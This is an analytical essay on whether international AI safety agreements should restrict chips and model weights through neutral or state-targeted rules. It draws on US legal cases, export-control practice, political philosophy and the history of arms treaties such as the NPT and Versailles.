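# Neutral and Targeted Rules in International AI Safety Agreements

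## What makes a rule neutral or targeted?

An explicitly targeted rule names the states, firms or people it restricts, either in its main text or in an annex. A facially neutral rule names no one and applies the same test to all, whatever its purpose or effect. Arms treaties, trade agreements and national export laws include both kinds, and governments trying to limit the dangers of advanced AI face the same choice of wording.

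An international AI safety agreement would be a set of commitments between states to keep powerful AI systems from causing grave harm. It could restrict compute, the computing power needed to train or run AI models, which comes from specialised chips that few firms can make. It could also restrict model weights, the numbers learned in training that allow whoever holds them to run the model. A rule on either could be targeted at a country that the others distrust, or it could be neutral and bind every country alike.

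### Laundries and a police exam

The phrase "facially neutral" comes from American constitutional law, where the "face" of a law is its wording, read apart from its makers' motives and its results. The idea goes back to *Yick Wo v. Hopkins*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1886. Six years earlier, San Francisco had made it a crime to run a laundry without the consent of the city's board of supervisors, unless the building was brick or stone. The ordinances did not mention the Chinese, but of the city's roughly 320 laundries, about 310 were in wooden buildings and about 240 belonged to Chinese subjects. Yick Wo had run a laundry on the same premises for twenty-two years and held certificates from the fire wardens and the health officer. The board refused him consent, a court fined him $10, and he went to jail for not paying. The board also refused some 200 other Chinese applicants,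 but it granted all but one of the applications from people who were not Chinese.

The justices freed him and raised two objections. The ordinances gave the board a "naked and arbitrary power" to grant or refuse permission, with no standard to follow. Even a law "fair on its face and impartial in appearance" violated the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection if officials enforced it against only one group. The same court had already upheld a different San Francisco laundry rule, which banned night-time washing in a defined part of the city, because it applied equally to everyone in the trade.

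Ninety years later the U.S. Supreme Court limited this reasoning in *Washington v. Davis* (1976). Police recruits in Washington, D.C. had to score at least 40 out of 80 on Test 21, a verbal ability exam used across the federal service. Black applicants failed at about four times the rate of white ones, and two rejected applicants argued that the exam was therefore unconstitutional. The justices held that the exam was "neutral on its face" and that an unequal effect did not make it unconstitutional without a discriminatory purpose. A court may infer that purpose from all the facts, including the unequal effect, even if it does not appear in the rule's text. The justices saw no ground for that inference here, because the department had actively sought black recruits, who had made up 44 percent of its intake since August 1969. They also feared that a test of effect alone would put many tax,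 welfare and licensing laws in doubt. Congress had chosen the opposite rule for employers in Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, under which a worker need not prove purpose and the employer must show that the exam fits the job.

The terms used in these cases apply to relations between states more easily than the rulings do. The Fourteenth Amendment protects persons within American territory and gives a foreign state no right to buy chips. In the laundry case, the justices also found no reason for the refusals except hostility to a race and nationality. But a government that refuses chips to another state will usually offer a reason, such as that state's weapons programmes. The dispute is then over whether the reason is true and whether it would be held against any other state.

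### Text, test and application

Judging whether a rule is neutral or targeted requires separating its text, its test and its application. The text is the rule's wording, including any annexes, and the question about it is whether it names anyone. The test is the fact that triggers the rule. It can be a status test, based on what an actor is, such as where a firm has its headquarters, or a conduct test, based on what an actor does, such as refusing inspections. Some tests depend on a thing rather than an actor, such as the material of a building or the speed of a chip. Application is what officials do with the rule in each case.

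San Francisco's ordinances were worded neutrally but applied unequally. The police exam was also worded neutrally, and every candidate was marked the same way against the same pass mark, but the results were still unequal. Trade lawyers call this de facto discrimination, which occurs when a rule with equal wording produces unequal treatment.

### How export controls work

Governments already regulate AI hardware, mostly through export controls. An export licence is a government's permission to send an item abroad, so a licence requirement is not a ban. Much depends on the policy officials use to grant or refuse applications, which may differ by country. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, handles licensing and can revise the policy separately from the licence requirement. It did so for certain semiconductors in January 2026 with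 its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, sorted the American tools into four kinds in CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, published in March 2025:

- List-based controls attach to a described item, such as a chip above a given total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip computing power in US export rules. In January 2025 BIS extended this kind of control to model weights for the first time.
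- End-user controls attach to a recipient. BIS keeps an Entity List of companies, institutions and people to whom exporters may not ship without a licence, and in December 2024 it added 140 companies at once.
- End-use controls attach to a purpose. An ordinary pump may need a licence if the buyer wants it for a chemical weapons plant. Since October 2022 the same has held for goods that would help to make advanced chips in China.
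- Services controls attach to work. American citizens and firms need a licence to support certain activities abroad, even when the goods involved are free of controls.

An Entity List is targeted by design. The other kinds can be neutral, but a government can confine any of them to one country, as the United States did in October 2022 when it barred sales of high-end AI chips to anyone operating in China. Many of its allies could not easily do the same. The CSIS researchers found that the European Union has no end-user controls and must use sanctions law to restrict a particular firm, and that Japan's list of end users covers only weapons of mass destruction and certain military uses. Neutral wording may therefore reflect a government's legal powers as much as its policy preferences.

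A rule that covers only shipments to a country misses that country's companies when they build data centres elsewhere. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) closes this gap with a status test. Exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to any firm, wherever it is located, if the firm or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

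### Five drafts of one clause

Suppose the parties to an agreement want to keep the most powerful AI chips out of dangerous hands. They could write the clause in at least five ways, listed here from most to least targeted.

| Draft | Wording | What decides whether a state is affected |
|---|---|---|
| Named state | No party shall export chips above the threshold to State A. | Its name |
| Annex | No party shall export such chips to any state in Annex 1. | Whoever may edit the annex |
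| Status test | No party shall export such chips to any state under an arms embargo. | Whoever imposes and lifts embargoes |
| Conduct test | No party shall export such chips to any state that refuses inspections. | Its own behaviour, as some body judges it |
| Universal | No party shall export such chips to any destination without a licence. | In the text, nothing; in practice, licensing officials |

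The Match Act, a bill before the US Congress, names the state it restricts, as the named-state draft does. It would ban all exports to China of immersion DUV equipment, which uses deep ultraviolet light to print chip patterns, according to Bits&Chips' *Dutch minister pushes back on US bid to tighten China chip controls*. Such a clause is clear about whom it restricts, but the restriction stays in place until the parties amend the text, however the state behaves.

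Listing countries in an annex makes a rule easier to amend. BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* sorts countries into groups, and clauses elsewhere in the regulations refer to those groups by letter and number. In July 2026, BIS moved the United Arab Emirates from groups D:3 and D:4, which concern chemical and biological weapons and missiles, to the favourable group A:5 (BIS, 2026). Clauses that refer to these groups now treat the Emirates differently, although their wording has not changed. A rule that names countries in an annex is still explicitly targeted, because anyone can read the names.

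Column D:5 of the same table works differently. It lists the countries under a US arms embargo, but under a note to the table, the State Department's own list prevails wherever the two differ. The State Department lifted its embargo on Cambodia in November 2025. BIS's *Conforming Change to the Export Administration Regulations for Cambodia* (2026) explains that this removed Cambodia from the group, even though the printed table still marked it as a member until February 2026. An international version would have to specify whose embargo counts. If it is one government's, that government chooses the targets for all the parties, even though the clause names no country.

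The Cambodian case also comes close to being a conduct test. The Secretary of State lifted the embargo because of Cambodia's pursuit of peace and security, including renewed cooperation with the United States on defence and transnational crime, but BIS cites no standard that told Cambodia in advance what it had to do. The inspection draft would set such a standard, because a state that admits inspectors gets its chips. A body would still have to decide whether a month's delay or one locked building amounts to a refusal. If that body then publishes the names of the states that fail, the result is listing by criteria, in which a general test produces a list of named actors. Drafters can also fit a conduct test so closely to one state's known habits that it has the same effect as naming that state.

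The Netherlands, home of the chip-equipment maker ASML, has a rule close to the universal draft. Since September 2023, exporters there have needed a licence for certain advanced chip-making machines. Whether a machine needs one depends on its type of technology or on a performance threshold, according to the translation in CSIS's *Updated Dutch Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*. Ministers described the measure as "country-neutral" in the Government of the Netherlands' *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023). Mayer Brown's *The Netherlands Publishes New Export Control Rules for Production Equipment for Semiconductors* (2023) notes that the rule covers exports to countries outside the European Union, so it is not quite universal.

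Actual rules mix these forms. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes an American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide more than 12,000,000 TPP of compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in a D:5 country or Macau. This provision combines a performance threshold, an end use, a status test and a named territory. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk of diversion, so a state can be named in a rule because of what others might do through its territory. The official announcement by BIS (2026) refers to data centres "in third countries" and does not mention China, whereas Morrison Foerster describes the American chip rules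 since 2022 as an effort to limit the compute of Chinese companies.

### Uniform text, unequal licences

Now suppose the parties adopt the universal draft, and every government requires a licence to export chips to any destination. For two years, officials refuse every application for State A and approve all others. The rule is still facially neutral, because its text names no state and requires a licence for every destination. But State A is just as short of chips as it would have been under the named-state draft.

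The U.S. Supreme Court considered this pattern in the laundry case, and the facts that persuaded the justices are a fair guide to what an outside observer would need to recognize it. Refusals and approvals divided almost perfectly by nationality, the refused applicants had met every safety requirement, and the city gave no reason for the difference. With chips, a split by country would prove little by itself. State A may be the only country that turns away officials who come to check where earlier shipments went, and any country that did so might be refused on the same ground. If State B also turns them away but still receives its chips, that explanation fails. Nobody outside the licensing offices can tell the two situations apart without records of the decisions and the reasons for them.

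Drafting can leave officials less room to choose targets. The justices contrasted the laundry ordinances with the ordinary tavern licence, where an official's discretion is limited to judging whether the applicant is a fit person. A chip clause could likewise list the permitted grounds for refusal and require officials to state which one they relied on. A clause that requires only "a licence" lets the officials who process applications choose whom to target.

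### Four effects to judge by

Whether neutral or targeted wording serves AI safety better depends on the rule's effects once it is in force, including its legitimacy and any retaliation it provokes. A rule has legitimacy when those it addresses believe they ought to follow it for reasons other than fear or gain. A state named in a treaty it did not write may well lack that belief, and a state that suspects a neutral rule was written to target it may lack it too. Retaliation is a restricted state's response to the rule, such as withholding goods that other states need.

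A rule can be overbroad or underinclusive. The universal draft is overbroad if it holds up chips for a weather service that threatens no one. The named-state draft is underinclusive if State A's companies can rent the same chips in a neighbouring country, the gap that the American rule of November 2026 addresses. Compliance covers both whether the parties enforce the clause against their own exporters and whether the restricted state changes its behaviour. The conduct test has an advantage here in theory, because a state can end the restriction by allowing inspections. But it will do so only if it trusts the parties to send the chips afterwards.

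## Why might naming an actor make a rule less legitimate?

A state that finds its own name in a treaty has an obvious complaint: the others wrote the rule for it and left themselves out. Philosophers and international lawyers have supplied the parts of a fuller argument:

- Laws should be general, so they should not name the people they restrict.
- Rules among many states should be general too, and set out how any state ought to behave.
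- Governments comply more willingly with rules that treat like cases alike.
- A general rule also binds the state that wrote it, which gives its author a reason to keep it mild.

If this is right, a chip ban that names State A starts with less legitimacy than one that names nobody, and its supporters will need more threats or payments to get the same compliance.

### Names in laws

The economist Friedrich Hayek (1960) argued in *The Constitution of Liberty* that people are free when they are not subject to someone else's will. He thought people could obey a general rule and stay free because its author cannot know whom it will affect or how, so those who follow it are not serving anyone's plans for them. They can treat the rule like a law of nature. A man knows that a bonfire on his floor will burn down his house, and that setting fire to his neighbour's house will put him in jail, and he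 can plan around both. But a lawmaker who names somebody does know whom the rule will affect. Hayek concluded that true law should "not single out any specific persons or group of persons".

*A Theory of Justice* (Rawls, 1999) sets a similar condition for principles of justice, which must contain no proper names or "rigged definite descriptions", such as a phrase built to fit one person. Rawls reasoned that a society's first principles must serve permanently as its public charter, so people in any generation should be able to understand them without knowing about particular individuals. He kept this condition separate from universality, the requirement that a principle hold for everyone. A principle that everyone must serve the interests of Pericles holds for everyone but still contains a name. The clause "No party shall export chips to State A" has the same defect, since it binds every party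 equally but targets one country. Still, Rawls was writing about permanent principles, so his reason has less force for a chip threshold that may be out of date in two years.

Legal scholars also credit the ideal of generality to Lon Fuller, who wrote *The Morality of Law*, but he supports this argument less than he appears to. Colleen Murphy (2018) points out in *The Rule of Law, Democracy, and Obedience to Law* that Fuller thought a legal system needed rules of some kind, fair or unfair, to be a legal system at all. He treated the ban on proper names as a separate principle of fairness. On his account, a clause against State A can fully qualify as law, and its critics have to show that it is unfair.

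### Rules between states

These writers had governments and citizens in mind, but the political scientist John Ruggie made a comparable case about states in *Multilateralism* (1992). He argued that an arrangement among three or more states is not necessarily multilateral, and his counterexample was the trade system that Hjalmar Schacht devised for Nazi Germany in 1934. Germany negotiated with each partner separately over which goods to exchange, how many and at what price. It often bought more than it sold, then made its partners spend the balance on overpriced German goods or invest it in Germany. Even if this system had covered the whole world, it would still have discriminated case by case. Members of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the post-war trade treaty, also negotiated many tariff cuts in pairs. But the most-favoured-nation rule, which forbids discrimination among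 countries that make the same product, extended each cut to all the other members.

Ruggie defined multilateral arrangements by their "generalized" principles of conduct, which specify the right behaviour for a class of actions regardless of particular states' interests or the pressures of the moment. He used military pacts as an example. In an alliance, A promises to help B if C attacks. In a collective security system, A also promises to help C if B attacks. A chip clause with a conduct test works like collective security because it cuts off whichever state refuses inspections, while a clause that names C works like an alliance against C.

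General rules have a practical attraction for states. Ruggie observed that members of successful multilateral arrangements expect benefits to even out over time, so a state can accept a loss today. A state named in a clause cannot expect this, because the clause will never work in its favour. According to Kahler (1992), in *Multilateralism with small and large numbers*, the United States opposed discriminatory arrangements after 1945 because it believed they gave the powerful more leverage over the weak and increased conflict. Yet Ruggie's own example of NATO shows the limits of general wording. The alliance was legally directed against any aggressor, but in practice against the Soviet Union. Its general wording organised relations among the members, who could all expect help, but offered the Soviet Union nothing.

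Ruggie presented his account as working hypotheses that needed more testing, and it does not establish that governments obey general rules more readily. The best-known argument that they do is in *The Power of Legitimacy Among Nations* (1990), by the international lawyer Thomas Franck. Franck wanted to explain why states follow so many rules that nobody can force on them. He thought that legitimacy pulls governments towards compliance, and that a rule's legitimacy depends on four properties: clear meaning, recognised marks of authority, coherent application, and a basis in accepted procedures for making rules. Coherence includes treating like cases alike, but Franck accepted unequal treatment where a principle explains it.

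Naming an actor therefore has mixed effects on a rule's legitimacy by Franck's criteria. A name makes the rule as clear as wording can, and it damages coherence only if the rule's drafters cannot give a reason that they would apply to other states. The theory's claims about behaviour are harder to assess, because a government that complies out of fear has a strong incentive to say that it does so on principle. Evidence about a rule's legitimacy has to come from cases where fear and gain would lead a government to break the rule, and those are rare in disputes over dangerous technology.

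### Descriptions that fit one target

The legal scholar Paul Gowder (2016) argues in *The strong version of the rule of law* that nobody can tell whether a law is general from its text alone. Suppose that a constitution bans proper names from laws, so the legislature may not enact "Thomas Wentworth may not work as a lawyer". It instead bars whoever lives at 1640 Attainder Lane on 30 July 2012 from working as a lawyer, and Wentworth still loses his job. If the constitutional ban covers the address, it should presumably cover his family too, and then it is hard to say why it should not cover a street, a city or any other class of people. Hayek's requirement that lawmakers be ignorant of their targets does not solve this problem, because a legislature that conscripts all redheads knows whom it is conscripting even if it does not know their names.

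Treaty drafters can also target a state without naming it. A clause covering "any state with more than a billion people and a permanent seat on the UN Security Council" would apply only to China. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which many states resent, reserves nuclear weapons for states that had tested one before 1967, of which there were five. A rule that only banned naming would push drafters towards clauses like these, which are no fairer and much less open about whom they target.

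Gowder concludes that "treat like cases alike" is empty until someone says which differences matter. His standard is whether anyone could justify a distinction to everyone subject to it, as equals. A law that reserves parking spaces for disabled people has a good reason to treat people differently, while a law that seats bus passengers by race does not. *Generality and hierarchy*, another chapter of the same book, applies this standard to the literacy tests that American states once used to keep Black citizens from voting. Gowder argues that the tests would not have been general law even if officials had applied them evenly. His standard is stricter than the one the U.S. Supreme Court used for the police exam, because it does not require proof of what the lawmakers intended.

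Murphy objects that Gowder's egalitarian reading packs too much into generality. Many people regard apartheid South Africa and the segregated American South as places where the rule of law existed and the law was grossly unjust, and she sees no contradiction in a rule being both general and discriminatory. In reply, Gowder conceded that he had understated how far Fuller and another legal philosopher, Joseph Raz, rejected an egalitarian reading, but he continued to defend his own. They disagree partly about what "generality" means. On either view, replacing State A's name in a clause with a description that only State A meets leaves any unfairness in place.

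### When states pose different risks

The strongest defence of naming an actor is that states often differ in the respect that matters. If State A diverts imported chips to a weapons laboratory and State B does not, treating them alike would ignore the reason for the rule. Hayek himself allowed special rules for a class of people, provided that those inside and outside the class equally recognised the distinction as justified. He did not require unanimity, but took majority support in both groups as a strong sign that the rule served both. He considered a distinction favoured only by those outside the class to be discrimination.

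Hayek's test works better for classes than for single states. A restriction on all states that refuse inspections could win support from governments that might one day fall under it. But if the class has only one member, State A, then State A's view is the only view inside the class, and it can veto any rule that names it. Gowder avoids this result by relying on what members of a legal community commonly think they may ask of an equal. On his account, people can't escape a law by rejecting the reasons for it, and the lawmaker's sincerity isn't enough to justify it.

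That standard is harder to apply between rival governments than within one country, because rivals share fewer such understandings. The claim that State A is more dangerous may be true and still persuade nobody who distrusts the state making it. A conduct test helps because it commits its drafters to a reason before they know every state it will cover. Publishing the evidence behind a clause that names a state would help in a similar way, because other governments could then ask whether the drafters would treat a friend the same way on the same evidence.

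Naming can also help weaker actors. In *Equity Outside the Courts* (2021), the legal scholar Maggie Blackhawk describes how people petition legislatures and agencies for exceptions to general laws. These petitions have allowed marginalised groups to shape the law, but have also made it more specific and less like Fuller's ideal. A small country that needs chips for its hospitals might likewise prefer an exemption that names it to a general promise that officials will consider humanitarian needs.

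### Whether a general rule binds its author

Hayek argued that the chief safeguard against oppressive laws is that they apply to the people who make them and that nobody can grant exceptions. He wrote that the rules of the Scottish Sabbath, which bound everyone, were irksome but mild compared with the restrictions that governments tend to impose on only some people. By the same reasoning, a government that must follow its own chip rule will not write a ruinous one.

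Whether a universal rule constrains its author depends on whether the author does what the rule restricts. Suppose State E makes nearly all advanced chips and proposes a universal rule that every chip export needs a licence. State E's chip makers would face paperwork and lose sales, but its AI developers buy their chips at home, so their access to compute would not change. A limit on the compute that anyone may use to train a model, enforced inside every party's territory, would bind State E's developers as well. The level of the limit also matters, because a ban on building anything stronger than today's best model would apply to everyone but keep the current leader ahead.

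Exceptions weaken the safeguard further. Hayek noted that some restrictions on private life, such as alcohol prohibition, were workable only because governments kept the right to exempt people. Export licensing consists largely of decisions about whom to exempt, so general wording alone does little to restrain the state that wrote the rules.

### TikTok by name and by definition

The U.S. Constitution bars Congress from passing a bill of attainder, a law that punishes specified people without a trial. TikTok and its Chinese parent, ByteDance, relied on that rule when they challenged a 2024 statute in *TikTok v. Garland*. The statute barred app stores and hosting companies from serving certain foreign-controlled apps in the United States unless their owners sold them in a way that ended that control.

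The D.C. Circuit (2024), the federal appeals court that heard the case, explained that an app could fall under the statute in two ways. The statute named ByteDance and TikTok. It also covered any company that ran a content-sharing app with more than a million monthly users and was controlled by a "foreign adversary," for instance through a 20 percent stake held by a firm based in an adversary country. For the statute to apply to such a company, the President also had to find that it posed a significant threat to national security, after a public notice and a report to Congress. The general route was still limited to four countries, because the statute defined "foreign adversary country" using another law's list of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

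TikTok argued that Congress had violated equal protection by singling it out. The judges answered that a law may name a company if the different treatment serves an appropriate government interest. Officials had identified risks specific to TikTok, and naming it let Congress address them promptly, while the general definition could cover later cases. The judges contrasted this with an earlier law that had affected a single media owner, where the only apparent difference between that owner and similar ones was "an accident of timing". They were thus asking Gowder's question about which differences matter. They also rejected the argument that the statute was overbroad because it covered CapCut, ByteDance's video editor, holding that the concerns about ByteDance justified covering all its companies.

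The attainder claim depended on whether the statute was a punishment. The legal scholar Matthew Steilen (2024) argued from the history of colonial attainders that it was both specific and punitive. Members of Congress denied both points in the House Majority Leader's *ByteDance v. Garland Congressional Amicus Brief*. According to Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, the judges found that the statute was not a punishment. They likened it to laws that keep certain owners out of a line of business, and found no unmistakable evidence that Congress intended to punish or was responding to past wrongs. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the statute in January 2025.

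A treaty that names a state could borrow this distinction by restricting chips to prevent future harm and setting out how the restriction ends. But ByteDance could, at least on paper, escape the statute by selling TikTok. The Congressional Research Service reported that the company maintained a sale was not feasible and the law would force a shutdown. A state cannot change owners, so a preventive clause that names one should include a conduct test.

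Being named also helped TikTok defend itself. By its own count, the company had at least 14 meetings or calls with officials about its proposed safeguards in 2021 and 2022, and it learned why they found the safeguards inadequate. It could sue before the ban took effect because the statute applied to it by name on a fixed date. The judges refused to hear its objections to the statute's general route because the President had not yet made any finding under it. A company that suspects a general definition was written for it may have to wait until officials act before it can challenge the definition, much as a person on a sanctions list can seek a hearing only after being listed.

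When the US government defended its law against TikTok, it admitted that it had no specific intelligence that China had made TikTok manipulate content in the United States. It relied on ByteDance's conduct elsewhere and on a prediction about future manipulation, to which the judges gave great weight. TikTok lost before an established court whose authority it had accepted by suing there. A state that named another in an AI agreement would gain less from the same candour about its evidence. The named state would have no such court unless the parties created one, and it would be unlikely to accept the deference that American judges showed to their own government.

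## Have arms control treaties survived treating states unequally?

Nearly every state has joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to its other members. It has been in force since 1970, so it offers a long record of how states behave under an unequal rule. Two earlier unequal arrangements, the disarmament of Germany in 1919 and the naval limits of 1922, each collapsed within twenty years. The Chemical Weapons Convention serves as a comparison because it gives all its members the same duties.

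### A date that makes two classes

The NPT names the United Kingdom, the Soviet Union and the United States only as keepers of the signed documents, and it sorts states by a date. Article IX of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The treaty opened for signature eighteen months later, so no state beyond the five that had already met this definition could ever qualify. The rule looks like a conduct test because it depends on something a state did, but it works as a status test because nothing a state does now will change the result.

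The two classes make different promises. Under Article I, the nuclear-weapon states promise not to hand over nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states to make them. Under Article II, the rest promise not to receive or make them, and Article III obliges them to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their nuclear material. In return, Article IV recognises every party's right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits them all to sharing equipment and knowledge. Article VI commits every party to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament.

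These promises are not equally easy to enforce. A non-nuclear state breaks Article II on the day it acquires a bomb, but Article VI has no deadline, so nobody can say exactly when a nuclear-weapon state breaks it. The International Court of Justice held unanimously in 1996 that states must conclude disarmament negotiations as well as pursue them, but thirty years later the five still have their arsenals. Each of the five can also veto any amendment to the treaty.

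### India's charge

India never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in May 1998 it exploded five nuclear devices. That autumn Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the Indian prime minister, defended the decision in *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (Singh, 1998). He objected that the world had two standards of national security. The nuclear powers and the allies they protected, from North America to Japan, relied on deterrence, yet they told India to do without it. He asked why deterrence would not work in India if it worked in the West.

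The NPT distinguishes China from India only by the dates of their first nuclear tests. China may keep its weapons because it exploded its first bomb in October 1964, two years after attacking India, while India may not because it exploded its first device in 1974. The American judges who heard TikTok's case used the phrase "an accident of timing" for this kind of distinction. Defenders of the NPT can reply that every additional nuclear state adds to the danger, so there had to be a cutoff somewhere. That argument justifies having a cutoff, but it doesn't give India a reason to accept being excluded.

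Singh thought the treaty's permanence had made matters worse. The NPT originally ran for twenty-five years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. He wrote that India could have kept its nuclear option in reserve if nobody had formally legitimised the five arsenals. He also objected to lax enforcement, since China had helped Pakistan's nuclear programme without being penalised.

Singh was defending tests his government had just carried out, so he had an interest in sounding principled. *India and the NPT* (Weiss, 2010) describes India's dual strategy of building weapons while criticising the regime as discriminatory and calling for disarmament. Singh also wrote that national security was his government's "lone touchstone". The unequal treaty gave India a public argument, but India had fought China and Pakistan and might have wanted the bomb under any treaty.

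### Who joined and who left

The UN General Assembly endorsed the NPT in June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions, according to *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1969). The IAEA's record of the vote lists Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia against. India and France abstained, although the treaty's cutoff date qualified France as a nuclear-weapon state. All 25 states that voted against or abstained have since joined, except India.

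Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan have also stayed out, and every outsider except South Sudan has nuclear weapons, though Israel does not admit it. Because India refused to join, US law and the guidelines of the main nuclear suppliers barred civil nuclear trade with it (Levine, 2015, *When Strategic Optimism and Nonproliferation Collide*), though the suppliers later made an exception. North Korea, the only member to have withdrawn, announced its exit in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The UN Security Council has passed a series of resolutions against it by name. Iraq and Libya ran secret weapons programmes while they were members, but neither produced a bomb. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* notes that no country has built one while subject to the treaty and its inspections.

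It is harder to tell how much of this restraint the treaty caused, because a government that never wanted a bomb might have held back without joining. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* covers thirteen statistical studies, of which six linked the treaty to less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no significant link. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu went furthest in dealing with this problem, comparing members with non-members that resembled them, including in their estimated likelihood of ratifying. They estimated that a state had a 6.65 percent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in any given year outside the treaty and a 1.14 percent chance inside it. If those rates held for ten years, about half of the non-members would pursue nuclear weapons, compared with about one member in nine.

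The method cannot fully account for intentions that governments hide, and a government that wants a bomb has good reason to hide that. CSIS adds that the hidden factors would have to be large to reverse the finding. Even so, the figures compare an unequal treaty with no treaty, so they cannot show whether an equal treaty would have done better.

### A paragraph about Iran

Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) meet roughly every five years to review it, and in 2026 they disagreed over naming Iran. Diplomats from 130 states spent four weeks in New York working on an eight-page document, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). On 22 May the conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, announced that they could not reach consensus. He called paragraph 15, which declared that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire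 nuclear weapons, "a very important reason".

Article II already forbids Iran, like every other non-nuclear member, to acquire nuclear weapons, so the paragraph mainly added Iran's name. Diplomats told the Association that the American delegation insisted on keeping it. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned US and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites, as an earlier version had. Because the conference decides by consensus, a passage that named a state needed that state's consent.

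Disputes over naming countries do not explain every failure. Viet mentioned difficulties with more than one section of the text. The 2022 conference also broke down over a passage about one country, when Russia objected to references to its occupation of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant. But in 2015 the United States blocked agreement over a proposed conference on ridding the Middle East of weapons of mass destruction. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, concludes that these meetings should not focus on regional issues, even if they cannot ignore them. Focusing less on regional issues would make agreement easier, but it might also keep out points that many delegations wanted to make, such as their concern over the IAEA board's finding that Iran had broken its inspection agreement.

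The treaty's obligations do not depend on a successful conference, but membership may be less secure than it was. Khotcholava (2026), of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, found in November that divisions persisted across the treaty's whole bargain of disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses. Iranian politicians were discussing withdrawal that month, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). *Iran's NPT exit debate* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, traces the calls to the attacks on nuclear sites and a loss of confidence in international safeguards. The main grievance there is neither paragraph 15 nor the treaty's two classes of states, and neutral drafting would not have resolved the complaint of a state that accepted inspections and was then bombed.

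### Five navies, five numbers

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the total tonnage of capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers, for each party by name. Britain and the United States could each have 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The ratio for the three largest navies was 5:5:3.

Japan had asked for 70 percent of the American total but settled for 60. American codebreakers were reading Tokyo's telegrams and knew that it would give way. In exchange for Japan's concession, Britain and the United States promised not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific. The deal made some sense for Japan, because American shipyards could have outbuilt it by far more than five to three. The Japanese navy still split over it, and some officers regarded a lower number as an insult to a sovereign equal.

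The limits held for battleships. Competition moved to heavy cruisers, whose numbers the treaty did not limit, until the 1930 London treaty capped those too. A nationalist shot the Japanese prime minister who had pushed that treaty through. In December 1934 Japan gave two years' notice that it was withdrawing from the Washington treaty, which ended the limits for every member. At a new conference it demanded a common upper limit for all the major navies, and it walked out in January 1936 when the others refused.

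Japan's demand for equal fleet totals would have set the same limit for all three navies, but it would also have given Japan command of the western Pacific, because the British and American fleets had several oceans to guard and Japan's had one. By then Japan had seized Manchuria and announced that it was leaving the League of Nations. Resentment of the ratio strengthened the officers who wanted to leave the treaty, but they had plans for the fleet that no treaty acceptable to Washington would have allowed.

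### Germany alone

The Treaty of Versailles is much closer to the named-state draft of the chip clause. It limited the German army to 100,000 men and forbade conscription, tanks, submarines and an air force. German representatives had no part in writing these terms and signed them in June 1919 under threat of renewed war. However, in the opening words of the military clauses, the victors did present German disarmament as a step towards limiting the armaments of all nations.

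That sentence became Germany's best argument. The other powers did not disarm to anywhere near the German level, and at the Geneva disarmament conference of 1932 Germany demanded equal rights. In December Britain, France, Italy and the United States accepted the claim in principle, within a system that would provide security for all. Seven weeks later Hitler became chancellor. He withdrew Germany from the conference in October 1933 and reintroduced conscription in March 1935.

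The Treaty of Versailles failed for reasons beyond its unequal terms. German officers evaded it from the early years, and in the 1920s they trained pilots and tank crews in secret in the Soviet Union. Allied inspectors left in 1927. German resentment of the unequal terms also made enforcement look unjust to the people who would have had to carry it out, many of them in Britain. In June 1935, three months after Hitler openly broke the treaty, Britain signed an agreement that allowed Germany a navy 35 percent the size of its own. Hitler had accepted that agreement freely, but he renounced it in 1939.

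### The same ban for everyone

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, gives no group of members special rights. Every member must declare and destroy any chemical weapons it has and admit inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). All but four UN members have joined. Israel has signed but not ratified the convention, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have not signed.

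Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and the United States destroyed the last of them in July 2023. India is the most telling comparison because it refused the unequal nuclear treaty but kept to the equal chemical one. Singh cited India's membership of the chemical and biological weapons conventions as proof that it would accept universal and nondiscriminatory disarmament. India declared about 1,000 tonnes of mustard agent and, at a cost, finished destroying it in 2009, eleven years after its nuclear tests. However, giving up mustard agent is easier for a country that has nuclear weapons.

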